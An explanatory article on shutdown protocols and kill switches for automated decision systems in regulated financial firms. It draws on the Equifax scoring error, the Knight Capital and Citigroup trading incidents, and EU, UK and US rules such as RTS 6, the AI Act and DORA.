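# Shutdown protocols for automated decision systems in regulated firms

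## What is a shutdown protocol for an automated decision system?

A shutdown protocol is a firm's procedure for stopping an automated system from making or carrying out decisions, moving the work elsewhere and later restarting the system. Banks, insurers, lenders and trading firms use these systems to approve loans, price policies, screen payments for fraud and place orders on exchanges.

An automated decision system can make wrong decisions while appearing to work normally. Suppose a lender's software decides loan applications using income figures from an outside data feed. One night the supplier changes the feed's format, and the income field starts to arrive empty. The software treats an empty field as an income of zero, refuses people who would have repaid, and sends the refusal letters automatically. The servers are up, answers come back in under a second and the error log is blank,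 so every screen in the operations room shows normal service.

Something close to this happened at Equifax, a US credit bureau that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax had changed the code on a scoring server on March 17, 2022. From then until April 8, some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out facts that depend on dates, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Equifax's analysis showed that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low. Equifax told the mortgage company Freddie Mac that about 12% of the scores released in that period may have been wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*.

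The extent of the harm is in dispute. Equifax denies wrongdoing and maintains that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. Lenders and insurers charged more for some loans and policies because of the wrong scores, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. In August 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for a class of perhaps 4 million people, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

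### Systems, firms and supervisors

An automated decision system is software that decides or acts without a person approving each case. It may be a simple scoring model or an AI agent, which plans and takes actions through other software, such as sending payments or changing records.

Supervisors differ on which systems their guidance covers. In the June draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), India's central bank (RBI) counts even a spreadsheet as a "model" if staff use it to set lending rates. In its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026), Jersey's financial regulator (JFSC) excludes established statistical models that other rules already cover, such as those insurers use to calculate their capital.

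For a shutdown, the more useful distinction is whether a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human in the loop approves every decision, and so has at least one chance to catch a fault. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and steps in when needed, by which time the system may have repeated the fault thousands of times.

A regulated firm is one whose business is overseen by law by a public authority, called the supervisor, such as a central bank or a conduct regulator. The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) draft guidance on model risk applied to eleven categories of firm, including commercial banks, rural co-operative banks, firms that buy up bad loans, and credit bureaus. The RBI issued the final guidance on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

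### Why a regulated firm cannot simply switch off

Turning off a faulty system is riskier for a bank than for a video site, which can disable its recommendation software and accept a duller home page. A bank's customers have payments under way, and the faulty system may itself be a safeguard. The security vendor Indusface points out in *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* that disabling an unreliable fraud model stops it from blocking honest customers but also removes a live defence against fraud. Sultan Meghji, who writes about AI in banking, goes further in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. He argues that pulling a system out of payments, fraud screening or collections without a fallback is "its own operational incident".

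Legal deadlines also keep running during a shutdown. US law gives a credit bureau 30 days to reinvestigate an entry that a consumer disputes, five business days to pass the dispute to whoever supplied the entry, and four business days to block information that resulted from identity theft. The CFPB found that Equifax had missed all three kinds of deadline. Equifax's explanations included coding errors, late document uploads and staffing problems. A firm that halts a faulty system and hands the queue to too few people can also miss legal deadlines.

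These pressures affect whether anyone will use the switch. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a kill switch exists only on paper if managers are unwilling to disable a failing system because critical processes would stop with it. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, but their argument does not depend on who makes it. The RBI's draft similarly asked for continuity plans, each with a fallback, that cover a model's degradation as well as its outright failure.

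A firm can also make the opposite mistake and carry on as usual after the software stops. The JFSC gives the example of a firm that relies on an outside AI service to help read new customers' documents. When the service goes down, the firm keeps taking on customers, and nobody sees the warning signs that the tool would have flagged. The JFSC suggests pausing or limiting the intake of customers, or having staff check the documents by hand. These remedies all act on the process around the software, which a shutdown protocol also has to cover.

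### The stages of a protocol

A protocol has six stages. The firm detects the fault, decides what to do, stops the decisions, deals with those already under way, moves the work to a fallback and restarts the system.

**Detect.** Ordinary IT monitoring would miss the lender's broken feed because it checks only whether the software responds. To catch the fault, the lender has to monitor the decisions themselves, for example the share of applicants it refuses each hour. It can then set a trigger, which is a measured or reported condition that starts a halt or obliges someone to decide whether to halt. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, generally prefers that firms set their performance thresholds before the outputs arrive. In its June 2026 consultation, it concedes that this may be harder with AI agents.

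A sudden change in a system's decisions can indicate a fault, but sometimes the system is working as intended. Upstart, a US company that uses an AI model to approve loans, saw its conversion rate, a measure of how many loans it approves, fall from 23.9% to 20.6% in the third quarter of 2025. The company said in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* that the model had tightened credit in response to economic signals, as intended. But it also attributed part of the change to the model's design and to sampling variance, and one stock analyst called the explanation confusing. The conversion rate alone could not show how much of the drop was intended.

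Slow faults are worse than sudden ones because a kill switch is no help until someone notices the fault. A model that drifts can make slightly wrong decisions for months, and Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, classes this as a failure of monitoring.

**Decide.** A person with the authority to act must weigh the signal, unless the firm has set the trigger to halt the system automatically. Duffus and May want that person named in advance, arguing that committees that share responsibility tend to stall when speed matters. They cite a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, in which about 72% picked either kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The American Banker headline presented this as 72% of banks lacking kill switches and failure reporting, but the survey measured how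 prepared respondents felt, which is weak evidence of what their banks have built.

Delay at this stage can do harm. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, Equifax discovered its coding error in March 2022 and made the first, partial repair on April 6. If those dates are right, lenders kept receiving wrong scores for at least five days after the company knew about the error.

A halt stops the system's decisions, in full or in part, and the mechanism that does this is commonly called a "kill switch". ThePrint (2026) reported that the RBI's draft asked firms for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". Such a mechanism acts at a control point, a place in the system where the firm can block decisions or actions. Examples include the gateway that passes applications to a model, the credential an AI agent uses to reach the payment system,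 and the queue that holds letters before printing.

The measure for this stage is the time to halt, which runs from the start of the fault until the last faulty decision takes effect. This includes the time before anyone notices the fault, so if a firm takes three weeks to use a switch that works in two seconds, the time to halt is still at least three weeks.

A shutdown protocol covers **in-flight decisions**, which the system has made or begun but which have not been fully carried out when the order to halt comes. Examples are a refusal letter still in the print queue and an approved loan that has not been paid out. The firm has to hold these decisions, cancel them or let them proceed. Decisions that have already taken effect need to be corrected, which can take far longer than stopping the system. In a separate error in March 2022, Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files.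 The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until November at the earliest.

**Fall back.** The fallback is whatever does the work while the system is off: people, simple rules or an earlier model. Using an earlier model takes planning, because someone has to keep it in working order. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in tests that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, so the bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. If the bank had switched, the old model would have been the obvious fallback for as long as the bank maintained it.

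**Restart.** Before restarting the system, the firm has to find the cause of the problem, correct it and test the result. The tests it ran before first deploying the system suit this well, and the FSB lists repeating them as a routine check. If the repair materially changes a model, the RBI's draft requires the model to go through validation and approval again, so the firm may have to rely on the fallback for much longer than the repair takes.

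### Kinds of halt

A full halt stops every decision the system makes. The FSB gives the example of disabling algorithmic trading, the field with the best-known kill switches. If a trading firm's program starts sending orders that nobody intended, the firm stops all of the program's orders, including the valid ones.

A partial halt stops one product, one group of customers or one type of decision. The lender with the broken feed could let its software keep approving applicants and hold every refusal for a person to check. Approvals can continue because an applicant who passes with an apparent income of zero would presumably have passed with the true figure. If empty fields also led the software to approve people it should have refused, the lender would have to stop approvals as well.

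A rollback restores the version of the software that ran before a change. It suits a fault like the one at Equifax, which came from a single code change on a known date. It would not help the lender, because last month's version would read the same empty income field and refuse the same people. A firm that rolls back by habit can lose an hour before it discovers that the fault remains.

Graduated degradation means stopping a system in steps, from reduced autonomy to full shutdown. In American Banker, Meghji describes four steps: throttling the system, constraining it, putting a human in the loop, and finally stopping it. An insurer might apply this to an AI agent that pays claims. The agent would first pay fewer claims an hour, then only small ones, then only those that a claims handler approves, and finally none.

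Meghji holds that a mature programme never relies on "a single red button". This is sound advice when customers depend on the service and a fault is only suspected, but it is less convincing when the system is clearly wrong and acts quickly, because faulty decisions continue through the early steps of a graduated shutdown. The FSB's description of a kill switch covers both complete shutdown and graduated degradation, and a firm may well need both for the same system.

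### An invented lender

The lender with the broken data feed is invented, and all the worked examples from here on use it with the same figures. It receives 12,000 loan applications a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, or 500 an hour. Its automated decision system normally refuses 30% of them. The lender also employs 60 underwriters, who judge applications by hand and can each decide 40 a day. The even flow and round numbers keep the arithmetic easy to check. A real lender would receive more applications at some hours than at others, and some would take an underwriter far longer to decide.

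## What has trading taught about stopping algorithms quickly?

The best-documented cases of firms stopping a runaway system too late come from stock trading. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, and each completed trade changes what the firm owns, so a fault costs money at once. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two such failures, at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup's London broker in 2022. Between the two failures, the EU began requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

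### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A Knight router called SMARS received large "parent" orders from the rest of the firm, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The fullest account of the router's failure on August 1, 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

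The trouble began with Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would send child orders indefinitely.

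In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

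At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, premarket orders began to pass through the router, and an internal system started sending automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted. Knight had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the orders that caused the losses went out, and a repair in that time would have cost almost nothing.

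When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an open order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. Their monitoring screen was little help because it showed positions without the limits that applied to them, produced no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

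Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. In 45 minutes Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace the positions would have passed the limit within the first second, and at a hundredth of that pace, within a minute and a half. An automatic stop tied to the limit would have kept the loss small.

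The decision stage failed next, after the market opened. Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, so it relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Engineers normally want to understand a fault before they interrupt a service, which is often right when the fault does damage slowly. At Knight, each minute of diagnosis cost about $10 million, if the eventual loss is spread evenly over the episode. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

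The team then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders still arrived with the reused flag, which without the new code switched on Power Peg on those servers too, so Knight now had eight faulty servers instead of one. A rollback works only if the engineers have correctly identified the fault, whereas cutting the router's connection to the exchanges would have worked whatever the cause.

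Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15 a.m., after roughly 45 minutes. The router had turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

Stopping the orders did not undo the trades, so Knight still held the unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

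Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

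### The US rule that Knight broke

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) had been in force for a year when the router failed. As the SEC described it in 2013, the rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

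These requirements do not include a kill switch. The rule mainly aims to block bad orders before they leave the firm, but Knight checked orders before they reached its router and had too few checks on the orders that came out. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have exposed the fault, because the router was turning 212 orders into millions.

The rule does not prescribe a shutdown protocol, but the SEC still treated the lack of incident procedures as a breach of the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access. A US broker therefore needs something like a shutdown protocol.

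### The EU's kill switch

EU law is more explicit. Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 3, 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12, headed *Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on any trading venue it uses, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

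The duty to identify orders makes a partial halt possible, because a firm that cannot tell one algorithm's orders from another's has to cancel all of them or none. The people watching Knight's mixed account had a similar problem, because they could see the total but not where it came from.

Article 12 alone leaves a gap, because cancelling orders does not stop a program from sending new ones. If Knight had cancelled every outstanding order at 9:40, its router would have kept sending more. Article 14 of RTS 6 addresses this by requiring arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system, a policy on using the kill function, and a way to manage any remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which could arise if a large trader abruptly left a market.

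Article 15 comes closest to a remedy for a router that keeps sending orders it shouldn't. It requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat automatically. When the strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off, so trading stops even if no one has noticed the fault. The system must then stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

Article 2 requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, always have either contact with the people who can use the kill function or direct access to it themselves. Traders have a reason to keep a profitable algorithm running, so it helps if someone outside the trading desk can raise the alarm with those people. But contact alone does not give compliance staff the authority to order a halt. Article 2 does not settle what happens if a compliance officer asks for one and the trader refuses,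 so the firm's own protocol has to.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, told firms that the law did not require one button for everything. A firm with several trading systems need not join them in one piece of software, and its kill function can combine switches with procedures. But ESMA insisted that the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately through "a single decision".

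This leaves firms a choice of design, but procedures take time. Suppose a firm has five trading systems, each with its own operator, and the head of risk orders a halt by telephoning the operators one at a time. If each call takes a minute, the last system trades for five minutes after the decision. The firm could not plausibly call that withdrawal immediate, even though every system has a switch. To halt them all immediately, it would have to reach all five operators at once or give one person all five switches.

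ESMA (2026) issued a non-binding supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in February, when RTS 6 was still the governing text in the EU. The briefing drew on a 2024 review of firms' controls, and its text appears in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill-switch logic. It also wants firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithms without the supplier's consent.

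The UK kept RTS 6, including Article 12, in its own law after leaving the EU. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK markets, has been reorganising the rules it inherited. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports that the FCA has proposed moving a related standard, RTS 7, into its handbook and revoking another, RTS 8. A UK firm should check where a requirement now sits before citing an article number in its protocol.

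### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader missed the mistake because the feed that supplied the price of the share index was down. The field the trader used to check the size of the basket should have multiplied the number of units by that price. The software used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. The invented lender's software makes the same kind of error when it reads an empty income field as zero and carries on.

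At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and large investment firms, counts 65 of these warnings as **hard blocks**, which a trader cannot override. Most of the 711 were **soft blocks**, which a trader can dismiss. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader clicked the second without reading the whole list.

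One of the soft warnings concerned the value of the whole basket, the figure most likely to reveal the error. Because the data feed was down, the warning showed only that the value could not be found. A second pop-up did show the total, still about $196 billion after the hard blocks had taken effect, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA's figures show how much each set of controls removed. The values are rounded.

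| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before leaving the desk's system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. It was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, and this slow schedule limited the damage at least as much as the controls did. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes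 the PRA's action as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

Almost 14 minutes passed between the start of trading and the cancellation. For about ten of those minutes, nobody at Citigroup knew that the firm had caused the fall. The trader noticed at 9:07, when a separate risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction.

The staff monitoring the orders did not catch the error. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the order. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering desk did not escalate them while it telephoned other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team should also have received alerts, but its software filtered out nearly all of them. That team emailed the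 covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

Citigroup had already learned from an incident in May 2018 that its alerts were hard to use. According to the PRA, staff missed one half of a linked pair of orders and the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by value, so staff worked through them in sequence. Citigroup's own review recommended ranking them. Four years later, the trader's pop-up again showed hundreds of messages together, without separating minor warnings from catastrophic ones.

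### Why hard blocks did what warnings could not

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. Citigroup did not extend it to London until 11 days after the error.

A firm can set a hard block's limit so loose that ordinary work never reaches it and still stop the worst mistakes, despite the common objection that hard blocks get in the way of valid business. A limit of $4 billion, for example, is about 69 times the trade the trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered.

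A loose limit is less useful when it applies only to individual orders. Citigroup had a hard block of $2 billion on each order in a basket, but 291 of the 349 orders got past the desk's hard blocks. At Knight, each child order was small and only the total was absurd. In its briefing, ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

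Limits also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% and did not review the change until after the 2022 incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the erroneous orders. A temporary change to a trigger needs an end date, or at least a review date.

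Soft blocks are still useful because an unusual order may be what a client wants. ESMA's briefing requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones as an earlier warning. It suggests that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. In Citigroup's system, a single click dismissed hundreds of soft warnings at once.

In the briefing, ESMA also says that a block does not count as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, whatever the firm calls it. RTS 6 allows a firm to let through a valid order that a hard block has stopped, for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so the person who made the mistake cannot also approve the order.

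### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

A kill switch is less useful for loan refusals and denied insurance claims than for share orders, mainly because the firm takes longer to see that something is wrong. Knight could have found its fault by counting orders, because 212 went in and millions came out. The hypothetical lender receives 12,000 applications a day and issues 12,000 decisions, so its counts match even if many of the decisions are wrong.

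A trading firm can also use market prices to value its positions every second. A lender has no such measure. If it wrongly approves a loan, the borrower may not miss a payment for months. If it wrongly refuses one, it may never find out, because it cannot observe whether someone who did not receive a loan would have repaid it. An insurer may learn of a wrongly denied claim only if the customer complains, and some customers will accept the decision.

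Suppose a subtle fault raises the lender's refusal rate from 30% to 32%. That adds 10 refusals an hour to the usual 150, and the hourly figure varies by about that much by chance. Over a full day, the fault adds 240 refusals to the usual 3,600, well beyond the chance variation of about 50. A daily count would reveal the change, but the lender would still have to work out whether its software or its applicants had changed. If it attributed the rise to weaker applicants and did nothing for 90 days, it would refuse 21,600 people because of the fault.

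Stopping quickly matters much less in such a case. Cutting the time it takes to halt the system from ten minutes to one would prevent about 1.5 wrongful refusals by the lender, while finding the fault a day earlier would prevent 240. Even at Citigroup, where the whole incident took a quarter of an hour, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem.

Bulk cancellation also applies only partly to lending. Article 12 covers unexecuted orders, which sit on an exchange in a standard form and which a firm can withdraw by sending a message. The lender's closest equivalent is a refusal letter still in the print queue. Once the letter has gone out, the lender has to identify the applicant, decide the case again and send a second letter. By then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house they wanted to buy.

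The lender is better off than Knight in one respect, because it can reopen a refusal and approve the loan. Knight could not hand back 397 million shares and had to bear the loss on its positions. But the lender has to know which refusals to reopen, and the trading rules are most useful to other firms in identifying these cases. Article 12 requires a trading firm to trace each order to its algorithm. If the lender similarly records the model version and data feed behind each decision, it can review only the affected cases. Without that record, it would have to review every refusal since the fault began, at 3,840 a day.

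## What do laws and supervisors require?

RTS 6 requires EU trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Few other regulated firms face such a direct rule. As of December 2026, no such rule applies to the software lenders use to decide loans in the EU, the UK, the US or Singapore. The EU's AI Act will introduce one for consumer lending in December 2027. Until then, lenders build shutdown protocols because of general duties and guidance.

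An explicit duty requires the firm to be able to stop the system. A firm can hardly meet a general duty, such as limiting the damage from IT failures, without some way to stop the system, even though the duty does not mention stopping. Guidance describes what the supervisor expects of a careful firm, but departing from it is not in itself an offence.

The difference between an express requirement and a general duty matters most after an accident. If the law expressly requires a kill switch, the supervisor only has to show that the firm had no working one. Under a general duty, the supervisor has to show that the firm's arrangements were inadequate, as the SEC did when it criticised Knight's lack of incident procedures. Published guidance makes that easier, because a firm that ignored it will struggle to argue that its arrangements were reasonable.

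### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies most of its duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Two financial uses are on its high-risk list: assessing individuals' creditworthiness (including setting their credit scores), and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list leaves out trading, lending to companies, and car and home insurance, and it expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud.

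Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed and puts its own name on it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a single output without halting the system.

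The Act does not define a safe state. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving. But if the hypothetical lender's software stops, the backlog grows by 500 applications an hour, and refusal letters already in the print queue still go out. The lender and its software supplier therefore have to agree in advance what "safe" means for each product.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider and the authorities. A lender that writes its own software is both provider and deployer, so both articles apply to it.

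The duty to suspend does not clearly cover every fault that produces wrong decisions. If the lender's income feed fails for every applicant alike, the refusals are wrong, but it is debatable whether they endanger a fundamental right. The case is much clearer if the feed fails only for people who receive disability benefits, because the fault then discriminates against them. If the lender waited four hours for a lawyer to settle the point, its software would decide another 2,000 applications. The lender's own triggers should therefore stop the system before anyone has to interpret Article 26.

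Neither article applies yet. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted that year, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028.

Some systems will remain outside the Act even after those dates. A system in use before the deadline comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender that leaves its scoring software alone could avoid them for years. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also suggest that the definition may exclude some long-established statistical methods, such as logistic regression. Many credit scorecards use this method to estimate the probability of default from a weighted list of facts about the applicant. A faulty scorecard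 can refuse as many people as a faulty neural network, so the method is a poor guide to whether a firm needs a way to shut the system down.

For lending and insurance, the firm's existing financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act. A breach of either article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

### Emergency stops on machinery

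The explicit duty to provide a means of stopping is much older for makers of industrial machinery, and the rules are more detailed. The EU's Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) requires most machines to have an emergency stop that workers can see and reach quickly. The stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. A new regulation replaces the directive on January 20, 2027, and keeps the requirement.

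Several details of the directive would suit a bank. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine; someone has to do that in a separate, deliberate step. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. At a bank, that equipment would include the software that prints refusal letters and the system that pays out loans. The directive also requires the emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

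The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Similarly, a kill switch would barely shorten the time it takes to halt a model that has drifted slowly for months.

The comparison is weaker for the effects of stopping. Stopping a factory press harms nobody and loses only some output, but halting a bank's payments or fraud screening can hurt customers. A rule for banks therefore has to cover both the stop and what happens to the interrupted work.

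### The EU's rules on IT failures

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers both, though for IT failures in general. It has applied since January 17, 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other kinds of financial firm in the EU.

Article 9 of DORA explicitly requires a firm to design its network connections so that it can cut or segment them instantaneously, to keep a problem from spreading. The rule is mainly meant to contain cyberattacks, but it could also help with an AI agent that has begun sending wrong payments, because cutting the agent's connection to the payment system would stop them. Cutting the connection is too broad a response to the lender's broken feed if the same connection also carries valid loan payments.

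Article 10 requires alert thresholds that trigger the firm's response to an incident. Article 11 requires plans to contain incidents and limit damage, and firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year. Under Article 28, a firm that relies on an outside supplier for an important function must have an exit strategy. If the lender's scoring software belongs to a vendor, these articles come close to requiring a shutdown protocol.

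The main gap is in DORA's definition of an incident, which covers only events that compromise the security of the firm's network and information systems, including the integrity of their data. The lender's broken feed probably qualifies. A model whose decisions get steadily worse, even though its data is accurate and its servers work, fits the definition poorly. A firm that writes its protocol only to satisfy DORA could therefore leave out the faults that its IT monitoring is least likely to catch.

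DORA's list of covered firms also omits lenders that take no deposits, although some member states have extended the rules to more firms. The invented lender would need to check national law to find out whether the rules apply to it.

### The UK relies on existing rules

The UK has no AI law for finance, and the FCA has said it does not plan to write extra rules for AI. The FCA and the PRA apply duties that predate the current systems.

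The operational resilience rules cover banks, insurers, payment companies and the largest firms of other kinds. Each firm must identify its important services and set a limit on how much disruption to each it could tolerate. Since March 31, 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules do not mention kill switches, but a firm that halts its payment screening without a fallback will exceed its limit if the halt lasts too long. In effect, the rules require a shutdown protocol to include a fallback.

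The PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to consider restricting a model when tests reveal serious weaknesses, which can include banning its use for certain purposes. The statement deals with decisions that a bank makes after validation or a performance test, so it gives little guidance on stopping a model within minutes.

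The strongest pressure on an individual comes from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager at a bank, insurer or other covered firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who let an AI agent make payments with no way to stop it would find it very hard to argue that they had taken reasonable steps. It is less clear how much testing, staffing and monitoring would be enough.

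In its January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that left consumers and the financial system exposed to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

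The Bank of England responded that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and make the financial system more resilient. The FCA has since published *AI in financial services* (2026), which describes examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its work with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out AI with the regulator's support. Examples are quicker to produce and easier to update than rules, and the FCA revised these within two months. But each senior manager still has to judge whether their firm's system is similar enough for an example to apply.

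An FCA-commissioned review casts some doubt on whether existing rules will be enough for AI agents. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the FCA's board asked outgoing executive director Sheldon Mills in January 2026 to study how AI could change retail financial services. In *The Mills Review*, he writes that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". He expects the main risk to shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms and consumers delegate more to AI. He recommends that regulators monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt their frameworks to it.

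### The US leaves AI agents out of its model guidance

US bank regulators have dealt with faulty models mainly through guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, advised banks to give their control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

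The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and ordinary machine learning. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents, saying that both are new and changing fast. A large bank therefore has less official advice on an agent that moves customers' money than on its credit-scoring model, even though the agent can do more damage in a minute.

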